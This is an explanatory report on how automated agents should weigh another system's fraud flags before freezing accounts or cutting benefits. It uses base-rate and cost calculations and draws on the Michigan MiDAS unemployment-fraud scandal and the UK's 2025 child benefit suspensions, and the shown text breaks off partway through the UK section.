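# When an AI Agent Should Act on Another System's Flag: Freezing Accounts, Denying Claims and Reporting People

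## What it means to act on another system's flag

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can send an email, move money, close an account or file a report. Agents often start from the output of another automated system, such as a fraud score, a face match or a label on a message. How much to trust that output becomes a serious question when the agent's next step affects a person who neither runs the agent nor knows it exists. Banks, benefit offices, health insurers and online platforms faced the same question earlier, with older scoring software and human staff. Most of the evidence comes from them, so it applies to language-model agents only by analogy.

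### The chain and its terms

Suppose a bank's detection system scores every account overnight and marks some as likely fraud. In the morning, an agent with the power to freeze accounts works through the marked ones. One belongs to a woman who has just changed jobs, so her wages now come from an unfamiliar payer. The agent freezes her account. She finds out when her card fails in a shop, and she appeals. Nine days later, a clerk reads her employment contract and lifts the freeze.

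The detection system is the *upstream system*, and its output is a *flag*, which is an alert, score, match or label that marks a person or transaction as a possible problem. The agent is the *downstream agent*, a term that also covers a person or an office in the same position. The woman is the *third party*, and since her account was in order, the flag on it was a *false positive*. Instead of freezing the account, the agent could have *verified* the flag by seeking evidence that the upstream system did not use. It could have *escalated* the case to a person with the authority, time and information to decide it. Or it could have placed a *hold*, a limited and temporary action that leaves time to check, such as delaying one payment.

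An *irreversible action* is one whose harm nobody can fully undo, even if the formal decision is reversed. A bank can reopen a customer's frozen account with her balance intact, but if her rent payment bounced on day three of the freeze, she may still face a late fee or an eviction notice. Releasing someone who was arrested on a false report doesn't undo the arrest, and a patient who went without three weeks of rehabilitation can't get those weeks back, even if the insurer later pays. A right of appeal helps less than it seems to, because an appeal starts after the harm does and only helps people who manage to file one.

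### Why an accurate detector produces mostly false flags

Looking only at the detector's accuracy makes it easy to greatly overestimate the chance that the flag on the woman's account was right. That chance also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are real problems.

Suppose 1,000 out of one million accounts (0.1%) are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts raises 950 true flags and 9,990 false ones. The *precision* of the flags, meaning the share that are correct, is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are honest.

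This detector is working properly. On a test set split evenly between frauds and honest accounts, its flags would be right 99% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming the two populations differ in nothing else. An agent that receives a score of 0.99 therefore learns little from it without knowing what mix of cases its makers assumed.

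Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) is an early source on automated alarms. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which perhaps 20 come from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real attacks, about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would have stopped caring by then. Two decades later, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates on the order of one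 in a hundred.

Payments look similar. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, built a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, and calibrated it to central bank data. Fraud claims that the banks accept make up about 0.0056% of Pix transfers. The simulated scorer ranked a victim's payment above an ordinary one about 94% of the time, which sounds excellent, and yet only 6.3% of the transfers it raised alerts on were payments by fraud victims. (Some of the rest will have been criminals moving the money onwards, so the share of entirely innocent alerts is somewhat lower than the remaining 94%.)

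### When acting is worth the risk

What the agent should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on how precise the flag is. An 8.7% chance of a bomb, for example, is enough reason to empty a building.

Write *p* for the probability that the flag is right, *H* for the harm of acting on a wrong flag, and *L* for the loss from failing to act on a right one. Acting does damage only when the flag is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*H*. Leaving the account alone costs *pL*. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*H* < *pL*, and rearranging gives the threshold:

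*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

Elkan derived a more general version in which correct decisions can carry costs too. The threshold can be well below one half. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a wrongful freeze does $500 of harm and an unstopped fraud loses $2,000, the threshold is 500 / 2,500, or 20%. A flag with a precision of 8.7% is well below it. If the agent can also run a $15 check that confirms 90% of real frauds and clears 95% of honest accounts, the expected costs are as follows.

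| What the agent does with each flag | Sum | Cost per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes the account at once | 0.913 × 500 | about $457 |
| Ignores the flag | 0.087 × 2,000 | about $174 |
| Checks, and freezes if the check confirms the flag | 15 + (0.087 × 0.10 × 2,000) + (0.913 × 0.05 × 500) | about $55 |

Ignoring every flag costs well under half as much as freezing every flagged account, which is a reason not to treat freezing as the cautious option. Checking the flags costs far less than either. The check confirms the flags on 855 of the 950 fraudulent accounts and about 500 of the 9,990 honest ones, so a confirmed flag is right about 63% of the time.

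A confirmed flag, at 63%, clears the 20% threshold, but that threshold assumes that the agent must either act or walk away. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the three-way version for medicine, in which a doctor can withhold treatment, test, or treat, and two thresholds separate the choices. By their reasoning, with the bank's numbers, the agent should ignore a flag when *p* is below about 2%, check it between 2% and 68%, and freeze the account without a further check only above 68%. A confirmed flag is still in the middle range, so if a second check of the same quality exists and is really independent of the first, it is worth another $15 before the agent freezes the account.

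### Delay, and what a hold changes

The $55 cost per flag applies only if the check is instantaneous, but money moves while the agent is checking. If half of the loss has happened by the time the check finishes, the cost rises to about $133. If more than about three quarters has happened, the agent would do as well to ignore the flag, because the check mostly confirms frauds that are too late to stop.

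A hold keeps the money from leaving while the agent checks the flag. Suppose the agent delays the suspicious payment until the check is finished, and the delay costs an honest customer $10 on average, compared with $500 for a full freeze. The cost per flag is then about $64 however long the check takes, provided the average harm stays at $10. In the case where half the loss would otherwise have occurred during the check, the hold is worthwhile as long as a wrongful delay costs less than about $86. A short hold can easily be justified even when the flag is far too weak to justify a freeze.

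Brazil's payment rules include something like this. A Pix transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse it. Zeimarani and colleagues report that in 2025 the official recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims. But the paying bank may first hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which it must execute or refuse it. In the simulator, a transfer that no analyst has reviewed by then goes through.

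The time is useful only if somebody uses it to review the alert. In the simulation, halving the team of analysts left 77% of the alerts under one fixed rule to expire unreviewed. Matching shifts to the hours when alerts arrived, with no extra staff time, cut the expired share under the same rule from 52% to 2%. These results depend on assumptions about how long a review takes and how often analysts get it right, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

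It also matters what happens when the hold runs out. In the simulator the payment goes ahead, so an overloaded team misses fraud. If a benefit office instead suspends payments until the claimant proves her case, an overloaded team leaves honest people without money for as long as the backlog lasts. Because that suspension has no end date, it is hardly a hold, and its *H* is close to that of a freeze.

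### Checks that repeat the error

A check helps only if it brings in new information. Suppose the detector flagged an account because an address record was out of date, and the agent checks the flag against the same record. The check will confirm the flag. If it confirms every flag, precision stays at 8.7%, the agent freezes every flagged account, and the cost per flag is $472, which is the cost of freezing at once plus $15 for the check. An independent source would have caught the mistake. The UK's tax authority dropped a check of that kind before it suspended families' child benefit in 2025.

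Even partial overlap can make the check much less useful. The $55 figure assumes that the check clears 95% of the honest accounts *that the detector has already flagged*. Those accounts look odd, so a check that clears 95% of ordinary accounts may clear far fewer of them. If it wrongly confirms more than about 31% of the flagged honest accounts, ignoring the flags is cheaper than checking them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects this to correlation. If two checkers have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same falsehood is

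*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) √(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is 0.5% if their errors are independent and can reach 5% if the errors overlap completely. The bank's detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, and its check errs on 5%. At those rates, a correlation of only about 0.12 between their errors is enough for the check to wrongly confirm 31% of the honest accounts the detector flags. Using the check is then no better than doing nothing.

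Gorbett and his co-authors had pairs drawn from 15 language models judge the same true and false statements. Using one standard method to read the models' internal states, they found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At 0.26, the bank's check would wrongly confirm about 61% of the flagged honest accounts. This figure is only illustrative, because a correlation measured on true-or-false statements shouldn't be expected to carry over unchanged to bank records. Still, real checkers could easily reach a correlation of 0.12.

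Using a second model from another company does not solve the problem either. In the same experiments, mixing model families barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim, which was 8.9% of the time across families and 9.8% within them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give a third. More accurate models had more correlated errors. An agent verifying a flag therefore gains more from a new source of evidence, such as a call to the employer or the customer's own account of the payment, than from a second model's assessment of the same file.

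### When to escalate

Some evidence is out of the agent's reach, such as the contract the woman sent by post, which the clerk who unfroze her account could read. Escalating to a person makes sense when they know or can find out things that the agent cannot, and are right often enough to justify the time they spend.

Researchers in pattern recognition began with a simpler idea, the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to decide. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The classifier should decline whenever its confidence in the most likely answer falls below a set level, which reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this rule is no longer the best one when the classifier's probability estimates are wrong, and the estimates of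 an agent that has neglected the base rate will be far off.

Chow's scheme also doesn't account for who receives the undecided cases. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out that the usual training method applies a fixed penalty to every case the machine declines, as though the person who receives them were equally good at all of them. They replaced this penalty with the person's expected error on each case and called the result *learning to defer*. In their example, a model is inaccurate on an unusual kind of melanoma, and its low confidence reflects this. It should still diagnose those cases if the doctor is even less accurate on them. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the idea in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), where one learned function makes predictions and another assigns each case to the machine or the expert.

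Suppose the bank has a reviewer who costs $40 a case, misses 5% of frauds and wrongly confirms 1% of honest accounts. Sending her every flag means 10,940 reviews and an average cost of about $53 per flag, hardly better than using the $15 check alone. Sending her only the flags that the check has confirmed means about 1,350 reviews. The expected cost of each confirmed flag is about $105 with review, compared with $184 for freezing the account immediately. The average cost over all flags drops to about $45. In this example, at least, verifying flags and then escalating the confirmed ones works better than either step alone.

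A human reviewer has limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of passing a case on as dependent on the queue, so a case worth escalating on a quiet morning may not be worth escalating when 400 others are ahead of it. The reviewer's accuracy may also depend on the mix of cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify images of galaxies that a model had passed on. People who saw mostly one kind became less accurate on that kind, apparently because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers. These were lay people sorting galaxies, so it is far from certain that the effect holds for fraud reviewers. If it does, a reviewer who sees almost nothing but false flags may start finding fraud that is not there.

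### Reviewers who agree with the machine

The larger worry about escalation is that the reviewer accepts the flag without question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contrary information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, follows earlier work by Mosier and colleagues in dividing the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most wrongful freezes are commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

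A system's suggestion can strongly sway the person reviewing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures do not describe any working clinic. But the readers' errors had become strongly correlated with the machine's, and in the calculation above, a reviewer like that adds $40 to the cost of a freeze and brings little benefit. This report therefore uses the narrower term *meaningful human review* for review by someone who looks at the evidence and can, and sometimes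 does, overrule the system.

The information a reviewer sees alongside a case seems to affect their judgment. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) surveys research indicating that showing experts a model's score can change how well they judge. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated mine detector. People who did not know the detector's false alarm rate reported mines more readily when the rate was high, while people who had been told the rate changed little in how readily they reported them. This is a modest argument for including the precision with every flag, because a reviewer who reads "8.7% of these are right" starts with a different expectation than one who reads "likely fraud".

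Language models that read another tool's output are in the reviewer's position, and they seem to be misled more by false assurances than by false alarms. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models program code to inspect for security holes, together with notes from an analysis tool, some of them fabricated. False assurances that the code contained a needed safeguard cut the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did far less damage, because the models looked for the safeguard that was reported missing and found it. This is mildly good news for an agent that receives flags, since a flag is an alarm. I would not rely on it heavily, because the models had the code in front of them, whereas an agent with a fraud score often has nothing comparable to look at. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a separate call test each note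 against the code, and then showing the model which notes had failed, recovered 12 points for one model and about half that for another, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

### Who counts the harm

All these calculations need a value for *H*, and the party that chooses it usually doesn't bear the harm. A bank that has to refund fraud sees *L* in its own accounts, while the bounced rent payment shows up in someone else's.

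In the card payment example in Elkan's paper, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against the decision-maker's own position before the decision. This is sound bookkeeping, because it prevents the common error of measuring different costs from different starting points, but it also means that harm to the customer counts only as far as it affects the bank. Zeimarani and colleagues found sources or calibration targets for many of their simulator's parameters, but they had to assume the cost of a wrongful block, which they set at 50 reais plus 2% of the payment.

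If the bank example valued a wrongful freeze at $20 instead of $500, the threshold for acting would drop from 20% to 1%. Freezing at once would cost about $18 a flag and checking first about $33, so the check would look wasteful. Freezing at once is cheaper whenever a wrongful freeze is valued at less than about $37. An operator who uses a value below that will conclude, without any arithmetic error, that the agent should skip the check and freeze all 10,940 accounts, including the 9,990 honest ones.

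## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013–2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could penalize people it flagged for fraud without anyone checking the flag. The agency used it to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits, decide their cases and collect the money. MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules that the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), but an agency could give a language-model agent the same chain of tasks today.

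### From a mismatch to a penalty

A case usually began when a former employer disputed the claim, for instance by reporting that the worker had quit, or when MiDAS found wages on record for a quarter in which the person had also drawn benefits. The agency asked employers to break earnings down by week. When an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it evenly over the 13 weeks.

Judge Batchelder, dissenting in part in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS spreads those earnings evenly over the quarter, at $100 a week, so her honest January claim looks false. Khadija Cole, one of the claimants who later sued, got a notice that listed her earnings as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

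Averaging wages is a reasonable way to find cases worth reviewing, as the same district court accepted in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020). The court objected to fraud findings based only on a conflict with averaged wages.

After MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not explain the reason for the flag. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The second was why the claimant had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the eight possible answers did not include that she met the requirements.

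| Claimant's response to the second question | Result in MiDAS |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had reported for her or filed her claim | Intentional fraud |
| She had not yet received the pay, reported net instead of gross, misunderstood the reporting rules, or thought her employer reported for her | Overpayment by mistake, to be repaid |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
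| No reply within 10 days (online) or 14 days (by post) | Intentional fraud |

People were usually found to have committed fraud because they had not responded to the agency. The US Department of Labor reviewed a set of these cases and found that most rested on an unreturned questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years back, so many of the people it wrote to had stopped claiming benefits long before. Those who had chosen email got a generic message that told them to check their online account and did not mention fraud. Paper forms went to the last address on file, and when the post office returned them, the agency did not follow up.

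A missing reply is weak evidence of fraud when the letter may not have arrived. Suppose 20% of flagged claimants have committed fraud, and 70% of those fail to reply, compared with 60% of the honest ones. Silence then raises the chance of fraud from 20% to about 23%. An AI agent that emails a customer and treats silence as confirmation would make the same mistake as MiDAS.

After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued a list of overpayments and two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more, with interest at 1% a month. The notices gave a phone number for questions, but Michigan's Auditor General later found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If she didn't, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then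 intercepted her state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages.

### Brian Russell's tax refunds

Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* describes the 2014 case of Brian Russell, an electrician who had drawn unemployment benefits between jobs. MiDAS calculated that the state had overpaid him $4,300. The 400% penalty added $17,200, and interest brought the bill to about $22,000. Russell did not know about the bill until his 2015 tax refund disappeared. Over two years the system took more than $10,000 from his refunds, over twice the supposed overpayment.

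He cut back on medical care for his diabetes, took odd jobs and lived for a time in a friend's basement. When the article appeared, the agency had still not told him why it had accused him. His union had filed his claims for him, as it did for its other electricians. If he had received a questionnaire and truthfully answered that someone else filed his claim, MiDAS would have found him guilty of fraud on that answer alone.

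Some agency staff had avoided fraud findings because they considered them too punitive. In the terms of the bank example, they put a high value on *H*, the harm of acting on a wrong flag. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised on the project, recommended that the agency reverse this culture. It also proposed that an examiner review each automated recommendation. Examiners would need a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree, which would make agreeing easier whatever the evidence.

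The agency also had a financial reason to place little weight on *H*. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the system's goals included eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. Suspected fraud rose fivefold, and income from the new findings and fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency recorded wrongful penalties as income unless claimants found out in time to appeal.

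### How many findings were wrong

The most quoted error rate, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016 that US Representative Sander Levin requested. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers examined 22,427 of them, overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462. The 93% rate covers less than half of the flagged cases, and only ones that the computer decided.

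Later writers often applied the 93% figure too broadly. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies it to more than 60,000 findings. The full review, which the State of Michigan announced in August 2017, gives lower figures.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
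| Full review, 2017: started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, 2017: both groups | 62,784 | nearly 70% |

If the 22,427 early cases are all among the 40,195, as seems likely, only about 74% of the remaining computer-decided cases were reversed, so the first batch was evidently not typical. The full review covered 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). It left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

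A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. Under a settlement in an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the agency agreed to review its old findings, and its examiners overturned every one that was based on a failure to reply. Some of those claimants may have been overpaid by mistake, and a few may have committed fraud. Cole and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, signed court judgments admitting fraud during their bankruptcies, although Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by accident. The 85% is best read as the share of computer-made accusations of deliberate fraud, which carried a fourfold penalty, that the agency could not support when it looked again.

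### Why 85% and 44% do not measure human review

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned cases to people or to the computer at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases in the human-involvement group as having staff involvement *and contact with the claimant*. Claimants whom the agency could contact were less likely to have failed to respond, and reviewers reversed every finding based on a failure to respond. So the computer-decided group would probably have had a higher reversal rate even if the staff's judgment had added nothing. Investigators may also have received the cases with the strongest evidence.

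The distinction between cases decided by computer and cases decided by staff was also unclear. Before the review, the agency estimated that 14.8% of its findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated" in the sense that the *Zynda* plaintiffs used, but the state later counted 64% of the reviewed cases as decided by computer. Staff could make findings themselves by applying the same logic trees, and the records of who had decided a case could be hard to reconcile with what staff remembered. For example, an employee swore that she had decided the claims of a man named Hyon Pak on the information she had. According to the system's log, MiDAS automatically moved his cases from "pending" to "closed" about four hours after a staff member opened them.

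The 44% still indicates how reliable the findings were when a person had taken some part. Investigators had handled around 9,900 accusations that were later reversed on review. Partway through the review, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 such cases. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. Many of the cases with staff involvement had therefore gone forward on the same averaged wages that can raise a false flag. Automation bias may have played a part, but staff who had to apply the logic trees had little room to disagree with them. Investigators needed the payroll record for the particular week.

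### What due process required

The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without "due process of law". How much process is due depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before he had had a hearing. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest that the action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
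- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

This is close to the calculation in the bank example. The private interest corresponds to *H*, the risk of a mistake to 1 − *p*, and the government's interest covers the loss from missed fraud and the cost of checking. An important difference is that a court, not the agency, decides how much the claimant's interest is worth.

Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued in federal court in 2017. Six agency officials claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected that defense to the due process claim. Judge Clay found that the claimants had a strong interest in their benefits, wages and tax refunds, that the risk of error was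 profound, and that the state's interest in saving money did not excuse the lack of adequate notice.

The officials had argued that MiDAS, not they, had made the false findings. Clay replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials had enforced what it produced. He warned that a contrary ruling would let governments escape liability by using new technology to do what the law already forbade. At that stage the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, including the 93% error rate.

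Four years later the same court ruled the other way on the two officials still in the case. By then the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits she was still receiving. The state had taken their money or refused them new benefits months or years after the fraud findings, once the 30-day appeal period had ended. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, held that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unconstitutional. The majority did not decide whether it was, but said that giving a computer program the power to make fraud findings made no sense, because fraud depends on what a person intended.

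Batchelder and the majority disagreed about when the deprivation occurred. The majority treated MiDAS's finding as an internal red flag and the later collection as the deprivation, so in its view the notices and the right to appeal came beforehand. Batchelder considered the finding itself a deprivation, because it disqualified the claimant, imposed a debt and became final unless the claimant objected. On her view, the questionnaire was the only process anyone got before being deprived.

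Her account fits better with how MiDAS worked, since collection needed no further decision about whether the person had committed fraud. What the individual plaintiffs knew is less clear. Someone checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the posting of the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted to leaving agency letters unread. Differences between people on points like these were a main reason the district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused.

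### Who could be held liable

No agency official ended up liable for damages in *Cahoo*. The district court dismissed the claims against three officials in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) because the evidence did not show that they had approved the policies or forms at issue. The other two, former agency head Sharon Moffett-Massey and former policy group head Stephen Geskey, won immunity in 2023. Geskey testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

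In 2021 the district court found enough evidence that two private companies, FAST Enterprises and CSG, had helped cause the harm for the claims against them to continue. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS, and CSG had managed the project and advised on it. Both argued that the agency alone had set the rules. The court accepted that the agency had the final say, but it held that several parties can contribute to one injury and that following a client's orders is not a complete defense. The claims against the companies were still pending when the appeals court ruled in June 2023.

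Federal civil rights law allows people to sue officials for damages but not the state itself. A separate case in Michigan's courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, relied on the state constitution instead. According to the State of Michigan's announcement of the settlement (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the plaintiffs had sued in time, but it limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. In 2022 the court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of the state constitution. The two sides settled that October for $20 million.

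A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. Bridge Michigan reported that the money would go to about 3,200 people, which works out at $6,250 each before legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that every member of the group would receive more than the state had taken from them. The state had separately begun refunding $20.8 million in 2017. The group was much smaller than the 49,910 people in the state's review, largely because of the cutoff date. Kohl writes that the agency was still pursuing some people whose findings had become final because they missed the 30-day deadline.

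Michigan turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Department of Labor guidance also bars states from using automated systems to decide unemployment claims without human review.

### Two federal rules that require waiting

Congress addressed a very similar problem 25 years before MiDAS, in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act governs programs that compare sets of records to find, for example, people who draw a benefit while earning too much to qualify. An agency may not cut, suspend or refuse federal benefits because of a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person of its findings and of the chance to contest them, and waited for the reply period to end. That period is 30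 days unless the benefit program sets its own.

Where income is at issue, the Act requires the agency to confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and the period in which she had it. MiDAS's averaging skipped the last of these checks. The Act probably did not apply to MiDAS's main wage check, though, because it covers matches that use a federal agency's records, and Michigan was comparing its own benefit records with reports from employers.

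An oversight board inside the agency can waive verification, but not the notice or the wait, if the data show only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that they are accurate. An agency can act before the notice period ends if waiting would threaten public health or safety. These rules don't cover some matches, including certain ones used for law enforcement or to intercept tax refunds. In 2016 Congress also exempted matches by inspectors general, the officials who investigate fraud and waste inside federal agencies.

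The second rule protects workers screened through E-Verify, a federal website where employers check whether a new employee is allowed to work in the United States. The site compares the employee's details with Social Security and immigration records. If they do not match, the employer must tell the worker privately and let her choose whether to contest the result. If she contests it, she has eight federal working days to contact the government office whose records disagree with her details. While the case is open, the employer may not fire or suspend her, cut her pay or delay her training because of the mismatch.

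The protection ends if the worker chooses not to contest the mismatch or if the government makes it final. It doesn't stop the employer from firing her for an unrelated reason, or from acting if it learns in some other way that she isn't authorized to work. As with MiDAS, a worker who does nothing can lose by default. But her employer should at least have told her about the problem directly, and the office that holds the disputed record, not the employer, decides whether the record was wrong.

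Both rules were in force at the end of 2025. The verification requirement is permanent law. A March 2025 executive order told federal agencies to share more of their records to find waste and fraud. The order is likely to produce more matches, but it cannot repeal a statute. E-Verify depends on Congress repeatedly extending it, and it went offline for about a week during the October 2025 government shutdown.

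## The UK's child benefit suspensions, 2025–2026

In the autumn of 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped families' child benefit because of a data match, and only then asked them whether the match was right. The American matching rules forbid this. About six in ten of the families were entitled to the money. Data matching at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, raised the flags, and HMRC staff acted on them without any AI agent. HMRC has now run three versions of the scheme with different safeguards, so the case is closer than most to an experiment on checking flags and waiting before acting on them. Most of the figures come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

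HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026–27. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. Parents who emigrate without telling HMRC can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC conservatively estimated this loss at £10 million to £30 million a year, out of roughly £270 million for all fraud and error in the benefit.

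### What the travel records missed

To find these families, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with passenger information from airlines. The Home Office sent back the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. In effect, the matching flagged people who had a recorded departure but no recorded return.

Both parts of that were unreliable. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancelled at the last minute still appeared to have left. The Home Office could not correct this with border-check data, because the UK does not collect it for people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold it for people arriving. The matching used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned.

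Journeys home through Ireland caused the same problem, because there are no passport checks at the land border. *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, published by The Detail, which first exposed the suspensions, describes "Maria", a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break in May 2025 and came back through Dublin. HMRC wrote that it had no record of her return and had stopped her benefit.

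Some people had not travelled at all. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes a parent whose child had a seizure at the departure gate and a woman who was in intensive care with sepsis when her flight left. HMRC told Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, that she had moved to Spain. She had never been there and has no passport.

The flags were especially inaccurate in Northern Ireland. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744 eligible. The flags there were therefore right about 10% of the time, compared with 39% across the UK.

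HMRC had tested the scheme in a 2024 pilot without noticing this. In the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), the record of a January hearing, the senior official Jonathan Athow suggested that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the problem to show. I doubt that 140 was too few. If those cases had turned out like the later ones, about 126 of the 140 families would have been eligible, compared with fewer than half of all the families in the pilot, and a breakdown by region would have shown the difference.

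The Home Office had warned HMRC from the start that the travel records could only give it a reason to look further, and could not establish where someone lived.

### Three versions of one scheme

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked up each matched claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers report wages to HMRC. They dropped the case if the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches, and other quick checks removed another 2%. HMRC then stopped paying the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

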